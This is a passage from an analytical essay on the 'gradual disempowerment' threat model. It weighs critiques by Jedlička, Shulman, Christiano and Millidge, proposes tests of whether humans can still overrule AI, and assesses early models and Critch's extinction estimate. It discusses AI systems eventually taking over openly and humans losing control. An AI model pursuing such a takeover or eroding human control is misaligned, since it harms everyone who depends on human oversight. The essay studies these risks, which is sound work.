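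His term "social singularity" refers to an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI before that AI exists. A forecast of gradual disempowerment might prevent what it predicts if enough people believed it, as might a forecast of the winning side in the minority game.

Unpredictable aggregate behaviour could therefore also work in people's favour. Revolutions often surprise even their participants, so an observer who saw only passive acceptance could fail to foresee a revolt the following year. But Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but people could still lose their influence in the end.

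Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the slow stage would last. Commenting on Christiano's post, he argued that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to reverse the damage, and if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano had already conceded in the same discussion that the slow stage might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps about a year before an open takeover. He emphasised it because he thought it was the last time people could change the outcome. If he is right, the loss would be gradual more because it lacks a single decisive moment than because it is slow.

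People might also keep control as owners, even if nobody needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that ownership may not be enough when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, and many aristocrats stayed rich. The example is therefore better evidence that power can move between groups of people than that human owners as a group would lose it.

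### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures but don't calculate any. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they would compare how much popular content people and AI produce. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand it.

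Most of these would measure how much people use AI, which could rise without any loss of influence. Suppose one company lets AI make 95% of its purchases, within limits that the owner can change at any time. Another lets AI make only 10% of its decisions, but nobody there knows how to reverse them. The second company has lost more control. A better test would be to overrule the AI occasionally and record whether the company could carry out the human decision, how long that took and what it cost.

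The modelling is also at an early stage. Chin maps a sequence of steps from capable AI to people losing their autonomy, but assigns no probabilities to the steps. In a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. Jedlička criticises the model for assuming that limited resources are the only obstacle. Because of that assumption, the model can't be used to test whether people would resist.

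Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, not the output of a model. To test it, a model would need to include how people respond to losing influence, and allow that response to slow or speed up the process.
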